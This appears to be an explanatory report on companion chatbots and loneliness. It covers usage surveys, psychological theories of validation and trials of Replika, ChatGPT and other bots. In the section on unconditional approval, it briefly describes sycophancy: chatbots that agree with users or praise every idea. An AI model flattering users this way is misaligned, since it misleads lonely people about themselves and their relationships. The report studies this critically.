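# Chatbots as a Substitute for Human Companionship: Loneliness, Validation and Commercial Incentives

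## What is a companion chatbot, and who uses one?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most familiar chatbots are general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, draft emails and write code. A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or a user sets up, to act as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Companion chatbots usually run on the same technology as general-purpose assistants, a large language model, which is software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. The Autonomy Institute's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in the UK, reports that companion products often add human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term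 memory.

Those features no longer separate the two kinds of product very well, since ChatGPT can also remember its users and lets them pick a tone. A person can ask a general-purpose assistant to play a girlfriend, or just tell it about their day every evening. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 companion platforms but still concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools dominate. Companionship use is therefore defined here as using any chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not it was designed as a companion. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) notes that earlier studies concentrated on dedicated companion platforms, although most companionship use happens elsewhere.

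### Loneliness and social isolation

Much of the debate about these products concerns lonely people and isolated people, two groups that overlap less than people might expect. Loneliness is feeling a gap between the relationships you have and those you want, so a student in a crowded hall of residence may still be lonely. Social isolation means having few relationships or contacts, whether or not the person minds. A widower who sees only his daughter, twice a year, may be isolated but quite content.

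Psychologists usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Daniel Russell and colleagues introduced in 1978. Respondents rate how often they have experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out. The full version has 20 items; a common short form has eight, each scored from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 8 to 32. For isolation, many researchers use the Lubben Social Network Scale, which James Lubben designed for older adults. In its six-item version, respondents state how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help, and then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and a total below 12 out of 30 conventionally indicates a risk of isolation.

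The choice of scale matters a good deal when assessing chatbots' effects. Someone who talks to Replika every night might well feel less left out, which would lower their UCLA score. Their Lubben score should stay the same because they have gained no relative or friend, unless they count Replika as a friend, as some users would.

The scales also measure some of the same things. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave both short forms to about 2,000 British adults, along with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Loneliness and social connectedness largely grouped together statistically, but some of the loneliness items grouped with low mood instead, so a high loneliness score partly reflects how someone feels in general.

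### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots decades before companies released them as companions. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it would ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Among commercial companions, Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Eugenia Kuyda's company Luka released Replika in 2017, after Kuyda had built a bot from a dead friend's text messages. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, opened to the public in 2022 and let users create their own characters. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse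 into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) reports that by that year XiaoIce had chatted with over 660 million people, Snapchat's My AI had more than 150 million users, and Replika and Character.AI each had tens of millions. Such totals can include people who tried the product only once.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 introduced a far more fluent conversational partner to people who had never looked for a companion. Assistants have since become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment in the user. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale.

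### How common is companionship use?

Estimates for adults run from 4% to about a third, and most of that spread comes from wording and sampling.

The British figure at the top of the range comes from the same survey. Before their trial began in spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third (33%) had done so in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of the people who reported any such use, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used products designed for companionship. They could select several products. A chart caption in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that these percentages exclude non-users. The report presents the same data and was published by the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind the survey. Across the whole sample, more than a fifth of adults used general-purpose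 assistants for these purposes and roughly 2% used dedicated companions.

That 2% is much lower than a newer British figure. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had used an AI companion at least once. Growth may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the question probably explains more. Enock and Margetts asked about any past use and let respondents decide what counted as a companion, giving Replika and Character.AI only as examples. Almost a third of those who said yes had tried one only once or twice.

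Both British studies probably overestimate how many people seek companionship from AI. Each team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched its sample to the population on characteristics such as age and gender, which does not correct for enthusiasm for technology. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos poll for the BBC. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship from AI, so a sample with too many heavy users will inflate the estimate.

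The best American numbers don't have this problem. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. About half used chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults had used one for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The 10% equals about one in five chatbot users. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support, so the two countries look much less different on a comparable base.

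*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, defines companion use broadly. Based on a May 2026 poll, it classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users" because they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Only 20% of this group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had used one for companionship when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4%.

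In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 64% had used Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI.

Age is the most consistent predictor of who uses chatbots this way. In the Elon data, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 qualified, compared with 14% of those over 65. Pew Research Center found that one in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, twice the rate for all adults. Gender differences depend on the activity. Among Enock and Margetts's weekly users, men's odds of seeking personal support were about a third lower than women's, while their odds of role-playing with characters were about 50% higher.

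Estimates for teenagers vary even more widely. The most quoted comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them "as companions", and much of the use was not for companionship. Michael Robb, one of the survey's authors, put the share using companions for social interaction and relationships at 33%. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports on an autumn 2025 survey that asked about specific activities instead. In that survey, 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

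The newest youth data come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (March 2026), which covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. In that sample, 37% of those who used AI, or about a third of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. "Discussing feelings" is a broader category than "getting emotional support", and the sample includes younger children, so the results can't be compared directly with Pew's. In Britain, the Autonomy Institute reported that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, about half of them regularly. Figures of 70% or 80% are best read as the share of young people who have tried some kind of AI companion, and far fewer rely on one.

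### What the companies see in their own logs

Surveys depend on memory and candour. AI companies can look at the conversations themselves, and what they report looks much smaller.

In 2025 Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI, working with the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. The great majority of conversations showed no emotional signals, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those that did. Emotional use was similarly skewed in a linked trial of 981 people. According to AI Frontiers, the tenth of participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT were more than twice as likely to seek emotional support from it as the tenth who spent the least. A September 2025 OpenAI study classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games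 and role-play. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that includes advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

These results don't contradict the surveys, because surveys count people and logs count conversations. Someone who asks for help with spreadsheets forty times a month and talks about a divorce once counts as an emotional user in a survey, but only one of their forty-one conversations counts as emotional in a log. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so even 1.9% is over 300 million. The logs may also miss some companionship, because the classifiers detect emotional content and might never flag a lonely man who chats about football every night for the company. The logs come from ChatGPT and Claude, so they don't cover Replika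 or Character.AI, where the share is presumably far higher. The figures are also becoming out of date as more people use ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that the proportion of American adults using it rose from 34% to 44% in the year to February 2026.

The surveys also show that frequent use is concentrated in a minority of users. A third of Kirk and colleagues' sample had turned to AI for company or support in the past year, and one in 25 did so daily. Among the people in Enock and Margetts's survey who had ever tried a companion product, 28% used one several times a week or more. Most of the worry concerns these frequent users, and averages over all users are a poor guide to them.

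### Why people say they do it

Far more people say they use chatbots for fun than for company, though practical uses such as looking things up often rank higher than either. In Elon's survey, two thirds of companion users had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, more than three times the share who had used one for company when lonely. Pew Research Center found that 25% of the adults it surveyed used chatbots for fun or entertainment, six times the share who used them for companionship, and that 47% of the teenagers it surveyed had used them for fun. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers in 2025 why they used AI companions, the top two answers were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%).

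Some surveys ask users for a single main purpose, which is bound to undercount companionship, so a low figure doesn't show that it is a minor use. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, participants had to choose the one "most appropriate" primary use from a list that separated entertainment from social or relational use. Someone who first opened the app for entertainment and months later was saying goodnight to a character could honestly choose either. Companionship also tends to accompany other activities, so users may not name it as their purpose, just as people at a pub would mostly say they went for a drink. People also find it more embarrassing to admit to seeking companionship than to being bored.

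In the Elon survey, the share of companion users who reported turning to chatbots out of loneliness depended on the wording of the question. While 20% selected companionship when lonely as one of their uses, 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone", and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. People tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them, so 38% may be too high. But boredom and loneliness are hard to separate even in a single answer. One respondent who enjoyed having "'someone' to chat with when I'm bored" also wrote, "I have no friends."

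## Why would constant validation appeal most to people who lack it?

Unconditional validation is approval that a person receives whatever they say or do, without having to give anything in return. Most people enjoy some of it. Psychological theories, most of them older than modern chatbots, suggest that it might attract lonely or isolated people more than others because they want acceptance more and have more to fear when they seek it from other people.

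### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argued that people need relationships almost as much as they need food. People want frequent contact that is pleasant, or at least free of conflict, with someone they believe cares about them and will continue to. Friendly exchanges with a series of strangers don't satisfy this need, and neither does a loving relative who never calls. Baumeister and Leary also predicted that, past a certain minimum, each new relationship adds less, so people with plenty of friends have little reason to look for more, while people with none should look hard.

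A chatbot can easily supply frequent, pleasant contact. It is less likely to supply a lasting bond, but Baumeister and Leary thought the decisive factor might be a person's perception that someone has a lasting concern for them. A chatbot that remembers a job interview and asks how it went can create that impression, whether or not the software cares. The impression may be worth most to people who rarely get it elsewhere. *The Double Jeopardy of Feeling Lonely and Unimportant* found in questionnaire data that loneliness was associated with feeling that one did not matter to others.

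Appetite can't be the whole explanation, though, because a person starved of company should want human company more too.

### Loneliness and the fear of rejection

Cacioppo and Hawkley (2009), in *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*, compared loneliness to physical pain. In their account, loneliness evolved to make people repair their relationships, much as pain makes them pull their hand off a hot stove. But loneliness also puts them on alert for rejection. Lonely people expect others to be cold, notice and remember slights, and act more guardedly. Others respond in kind, which confirms the expectation.

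Some of the evidence for this comes from a study in which researchers paged participants nine times a day for a week. The lonely ones reported more negative and less satisfying encounters. In a brain-imaging study of about two dozen people, lonelier participants had a weaker response in a region involved in reward when they saw pleasant pictures of people.

The evidence on watchfulness is weaker. In a standard test, participants name the colour in which a word appears, and they answer more slowly if the word's meaning grabs their attention. Cacioppo and Hawkley cited a study in which negative social words slowed lonely people more than other people. Restrepo, Silver and colleagues found no such effect when they pooled four datasets with 414 participants for *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* (2025). They note that eye-tracking studies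 and a version of the test with spoken words did find differences, so lonely people may be watchful in ways the written test misses. The findings about unpleasant encounters don't depend on that test.

How long someone has been lonely probably matters too. According to research reviewed in *Loneliness and socioemotional memory*, loneliness can make people more sensitive to chances to reconnect, but if it persists, they may come to see others negatively and avoid them. A student who has just moved to a new city may be keen to meet people, while someone who has been lonely for ten years may have stopped trying.

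A chatbot offers company with much less risk to someone who has stopped trying to connect with other people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that confiding in a friend can bring embarrassment, judgement or the feeling of being a burden, and that friends are often asleep or busy when they are needed. A chatbot replies at 3am and won't mention the conversation to mutual friends.

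### Seeing a mind in the software

Approval means more when it seems to come from someone. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who lack human company compensate by anthropomorphising, or seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. Their three studies supported this both for chronically lonely people and for people the researchers had made to feel lonely. The effects appeared in how people saw gadgets and pets, and in their belief in God.

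Jennifer Bartz and colleagues later replicated the gadget result with 178 people, who rated objects such as an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* reports that participants in that study who first wrote about someone they were close to saw the gadgets as less human. It also reports that attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and signs of rejection, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

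The link with loneliness itself now looks weak. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the gadget, pet and religion measures with 885 Americans and found little or no relationship. In an editor's assessment of the study, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) called it a non-replication, although the study's reviewer was concerned that participants had anthropomorphised so little.

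A trial with a real chatbot also found almost no link between people's loneliness and how human they found the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. In the Replika group, the correlation with loneliness at the start was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with wanting company, measured with three statements including "I want or need company right now", was 0.40. People can be lonely and no longer want company, perhaps because they have come to distrust others, and those who still want it seem to find a chatbot most human.

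### Snacks, surrogates and attachment figures

People found substitutes for company long before chatbots existed. In 2005 Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles described "social snacking", such as rereading old letters or looking at family photographs, which eases the need for company without satisfying it. Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg's *Social surrogacy* (2009) proposed that a favourite television programme can make viewers feel that they belong. According to the University at Buffalo, their first study surveyed 701 undergraduates, who reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely. In a later experiment, thinking about a favourite programme made rejection-related words come to mind less readily.

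*People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* points out that television characters have an advantage over friends because they can't reject, betray or permanently leave anyone. Unlike chatbots, though, they can't respond to anyone's troubles. But Gabriel and Schneider (2024) argue in *The Need for Social Embeddedness* that people watch television and go to concerts partly to feel that they belong to a wider society, and a private conversation with software offers little of that feeling.

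*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) draws on attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers. People in distress seek out an attachment figure, someone they see as reliable or protective. When the people close to them are unreliable, they are more likely to become attached to something less conventional, such as an object.

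De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features, and classifies only AI companions as having all seven. Pets are available and don't judge, but they can't put a feeling into words or agree that it makes sense. Humans can do both, but they are often busy and sometimes critical. The classifications are De Freitas's own judgements, and one of the features, sentience, means only that people perceive an inner life.

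Survey evidence suggests that how close users feel to a chatbot also depends on the product. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. These rankings can't show whether Replika made its users feel so close or attracted people who already had few close relationships.

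### What is approval worth if it never varies?

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist whose style ELIZA's best-known script imitated, argued in the 1950s that clients change when a therapist offers them "unconditional positive regard", a warm acceptance of the person that doesn't depend on what they say or feel. A therapist can accept a client's fury at his brother without agreeing that the brother deserves it, whereas a chatbot may well agree that he does, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Rogers also insisted that the therapist be genuine, and expected clients to rely more on their own judgement as therapy went on.

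Mark Leary's sociometer theory suggests another problem. Leary and colleagues proposed in 1995 that self-esteem works as a gauge of how much other people value us, and a gauge is useful only if its reading can change. Suppose a friend approves of 80% of what you say when you are good company and 20% when you are a bore. Each sign of approval then multiplies the odds that you are good company by four. If a chatbot approves 98% of the time in both cases, its approval multiplies the odds by one, so you learn nothing about your standing. (All these percentages are invented.)

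People sometimes take account of what others' treatment of them means. In one of Leary's experiments, participants' self-esteem fell when they thought a group had chosen to exclude them, but not when they thought the exclusion was random. Yet people also react to treatment they know is meaningless. In 2004, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson had people play a computerised ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing to them. Participants felt worse even when they knew the computer controlled the other players. If software can make people feel snubbed, it can probably make them feel welcome too, even though its treatment of them is no evidence of how other people see them.

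William Swann's self-verification theory predicts that some lonely people will resist constant approval. Swann argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if that view is unflattering, because being seen that way makes the world more predictable. In a 1987 experiment by Swann and colleagues, people with a low opinion of themselves felt better after praise but considered it less accurate than criticism. Lonely people often have low self-esteem, so a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant could put off some of the people who most want approval.

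Validation doesn't have to be praise, however. A reply like "That sounds exhausting" affirms a feeling and gives a user with low self-regard nothing to dispute. And if praise lifts someone's mood without changing their low opinion of themselves, they will soon need more, which a chatbot can provide all day. This reasoning about chatbots is speculative, since Swann's experiments used feedback from people.

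### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how hunger for company and fear of rejection might combine. Imagine someone deciding whether to message an acquaintance or open a chatbot. Let p be the chance of acceptance they expect, a the value of being accepted, r the pain of rejection and c the effort involved. Seeking human contact is worth

p·a − (1 − p)·r − c

and the person does it if the result exceeds v, the value of an evening with the chatbot. Every number below is invented. For all three people, a = 10 and v = 3.

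| Person | p | r | c | Value of seeking people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 | People |
| New to the city | 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 | Chatbot |
| Isolated | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 | Chatbot |

The isolated person chooses the chatbot because they expect more rejection than the connected person does, mind it more and have to make more effort. They like the chatbot no more than the others do. Their hunger for company (a) would have to rise a lot, from 10 to more than 27.5, before people became the better choice.

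The example also suggests who might lose human contact because of a chatbot. If an evening alone is worth 0, the newcomer would go out without a chatbot but stays in with one. The isolated person stays in either way, so they lose no human contact. But loneliness is supposed to hurt, so an evening alone may be worth less than 0. If it is worth −5, the isolated person would go out without a chatbot, since going out is worth −4, but would stay in with one.

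Lack of practice could then keep p low. With these numbers, the isolated person chooses people only once p exceeds 0.75. If each attempt at conversation raised p by 0.05, passing that point would take eight attempts, and someone who decides one evening at a time would never make the first. The isolated person may also underestimate p. Erica Boothby and colleagues found in 2018 that strangers who had just talked tended to underestimate how much the other person liked them. Someone who stays at home can't discover this. Bartz and colleagues similarly worried that anthropomorphised gadgets might let disconnected people put off the riskier work of making friends.

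Chatbots could also raise p or lower c. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment in which Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. People who practised it with AI were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin. But these participants all had someone to talk to already, and an isolated person may have nobody to rehearse for.

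### Testing the mechanisms

Experiments have tested several of these ideas separately, mostly on people who were not especially isolated.

The most direct test of comfort after rejection is a 2020 experiment by Mauro de Gennaro, Eva Krumhuber and Gale Lucas. They excluded participants on a simulated social media site, then had them describe the experience to a chatbot. The chatbot either expressed sympathy or merely thanked them for their feedback, and participants who received sympathy ended up in a better mood. This shows that kind words from software can ease the hurt of a recent rejection, but the researchers measured mood only straight afterwards and compared the sympathetic chatbot only with a rather cold one.

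Part of the comfort seems to come from feeling heard. De Freitas reports that this feeling, more than the chatbot's conversational ability, explained why talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply from either an AI or another person. They labeled each reply as coming from an AI or a human, regardless of who wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they were told a reply came from an AI.

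Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same kind of penalty in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, published in 2025. People rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. That fits Baumeister and Leary's theory, since an expression of care means less if nobody seems to feel it. People who use ChatGPT or Replika know they are talking to software, so the penalty presumably already affects them to some extent. It may matter less to someone whose only alternative is no reply.

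It is harder to establish whether comfort from a chatbot makes people less inclined to seek out humans. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria asked 167 students to read a scenario in which they talked to either an empathetic or a robotic chatbot. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the empathetic version raised students' ratings of their personal wellbeing but lowered their motivation to socialise in person. Perceived closeness to the chatbot accounted for both effects. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were stronger when participants imagined the chatbot sitting in the room with them through augmented reality. But the students in both experiments were predicting how they would feel about a chatbot they had not used, and people may be poor judges of that.

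Shi and colleagues have better evidence, from a 981-person trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, and said before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people assigned non-personal topics, which suggests that personal conversation, and not just time spent with AI, shifted preferences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour, and these figures don't show whether anyone called a friend less often.

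In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who chatted with Replika wanted company more than people who played word games did, both after one week and after two. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages at one week were 1.95 and 1.46. The difference had gone by the end of the third week. A chatbot that satisfied the need to belong should have reduced the desire for company, so the conversations may have increased that need instead. But the trial measured this desire with three statements that mention only wanting company, support or a person to talk to, and some participants may have been thinking of Replika when they responded.

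## Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

People generally feel less lonely straight after talking to a friendly chatbot. Studies lasting between two weeks and a year have mostly found either no lasting benefit or slightly more loneliness. The largest of them, a trial with more than 12,000 French adults, found that a month of daily personal conversations with AI left people lonelier.

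Users' own accounts are more favourable. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, collected about 47,000 App Store reviews of six chatbot apps. Nearly a fifth of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, and those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. But people who felt no better may have deleted the app without reviewing it, and lonely people may rate such apps more highly. One reviewer of Cleverbot, an older chatbot, wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". To measure a chatbot's effect on loneliness, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who did something else.

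### Fifteen minutes, then a week

De Freitas and colleagues ran one such comparison in April 2023. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, a chatbot running on a version of GPT-3, and others talked to Jessie but believed it was human. The rest exchanged messages with another participant, used YouTube or did nothing. Before and after, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale on a 100-point scale.

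| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The reduction was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much people differ from one another. Few people would expect the conversation with a person to help much either, since it was a 15-minute typed chat with a stranger from the same website.

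Comparing the chatbot with doing nothing overstates its benefit, because people in the do-nothing group had to sit without devices, pets or company and became lonelier. YouTube is a fairer comparison, but the evidence that the chatbot beats it is thin. Calculated from the published statistics, the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had failed one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers ignored it.

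A year later the team tested daily conversations for a week. By then Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. The analysis covered 314 people who talked to it for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only reported their loneliness each day. Among Jessie's users, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, from 36.6 to 30.7. After their sessions they were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

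The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had, Jessie's users should have started each new session less lonely than people who had never talked to it. Their loneliness score before a session averaged 36.6, while the comparison group's averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth.

Loneliness also fell gradually over the week among people who only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Researchers can't credit a chatbot with a fall in loneliness during a study unless they also follow people who don't use one. Dropout is another concern, since 23% of the chatbot group left early, compared with 14% of the comparison group, although including the dropouts gave similar results.

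The researchers narrowed their claim before publication. The 2024 draft said AI companions can reduce loneliness over a day and a week. The later text, which Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, says they can reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over those periods.

A further experiment with 1,381 people suggests that a chatbot's warmth accounts for most of this relief. Participants talked to Jessie, to a general assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional, or to a bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three ran on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the third bot. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the third bot. Feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage over the assistant as Jessie's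 conversational skill did. But people rated the chatbot at the same time as their own loneliness, so those who had cheered up may have remembered Jessie as a better listener. The assistant was also much colder than ChatGPT usually is, so its small effect may not apply to ordinary assistants.

People who are asked how lonely they are before and after a friendly chat can also guess which answer the researchers hope for. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people about loneliness only after they had used a chatbot. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 and those who had used the arithmetic and grammar bot scored 36.9, so the effect doesn't depend on asking twice.

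### Two weeks with a chatbot or a classmate

Jessie did as well as a stranger over 15 minutes, but a stranger can become an acquaintance over two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether that matters. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes their study of 296 first-semester students, which was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. They randomly assigned each student to text another first-year student every day, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry.

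Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had instructions to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and on day 15, and that only those who texted another student were less lonely by then. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in that group, compared with about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups.

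Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the relief people got from Jessie. But these brief improvements did not lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

Sam failed despite expressing more empathy than the human partners did, according to Li and colleagues' analysis of the messages, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Students, however, expressed far more empathy towards each other than towards Sam. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter. The study didn't test that explanation directly. Another, more mundane explanation is that a fellow student can introduce you to their friends or suggest lunch. A third of the students who texted each other swapped contact details at the end.

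The comparison also favoured the human partners, who had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas raises this objection and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to start with, which left less room for improvement, although texting another student still helped. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that university students have plenty of chances to meet people and that chatbots might do more for people who don't.

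Another controlled study of college students did find that Replika eased loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* cautions that participants probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve, and that this may have influenced their answers. Li's students would have had similar expectations of a chatbot that behaved like a friend, but Li's study also compared the chatbot with journal writing and real classmates.

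### Three weeks of Replika

Guingrich and Graziano also found no overall benefit in a trial that compared daily Replika conversations with daily word games. They gave participants the full UCLA scale four times, along with an 18-item questionnaire about social health, covering topics such as belonging to a community and enjoying time with others. Replika users' loneliness, social health and relationships didn't change significantly compared with those of the word-game players.

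Word games are a good comparison because they also take ten minutes a day and involve typing. But with only about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time. Repeated surveys make a trial somewhat more sensitive, but this one could still easily have missed a lasting benefit or harm as large as the immediate relief in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

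Participants also rated whether their daily task had helped or harmed their dealings with family and friends. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects. For this analysis, Guingrich and Graziano ignored the direction of the effect, so a person who thought Replika had greatly improved their marriage counted the same as one who thought it had greatly damaged it. The result therefore isn't evidence that humanlike chatbots make relationships worse.

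### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The design of the trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab can't show that chatbots make people lonely, although the trial is often cited as evidence that they do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT. The groups differed in what participants talked about (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked) and how they communicated with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which means distress at losing access to a chatbot or needing it to manage one's feelings.

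In the March 2025 version of the paper, participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end of the month. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. News outlets reported both findings, but neither shows how using ChatGPT affected participants.

All nine groups used ChatGPT, so nobody knows how lonely the participants would have been without it. They might have become less lonely anyway, as did the people in De Freitas and colleagues' study who only answered daily questions. Participants also chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily task. If two participants start the month equally lonely and one's partner moves out in the second week, that person will probably talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT helped. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for something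 that happened later.

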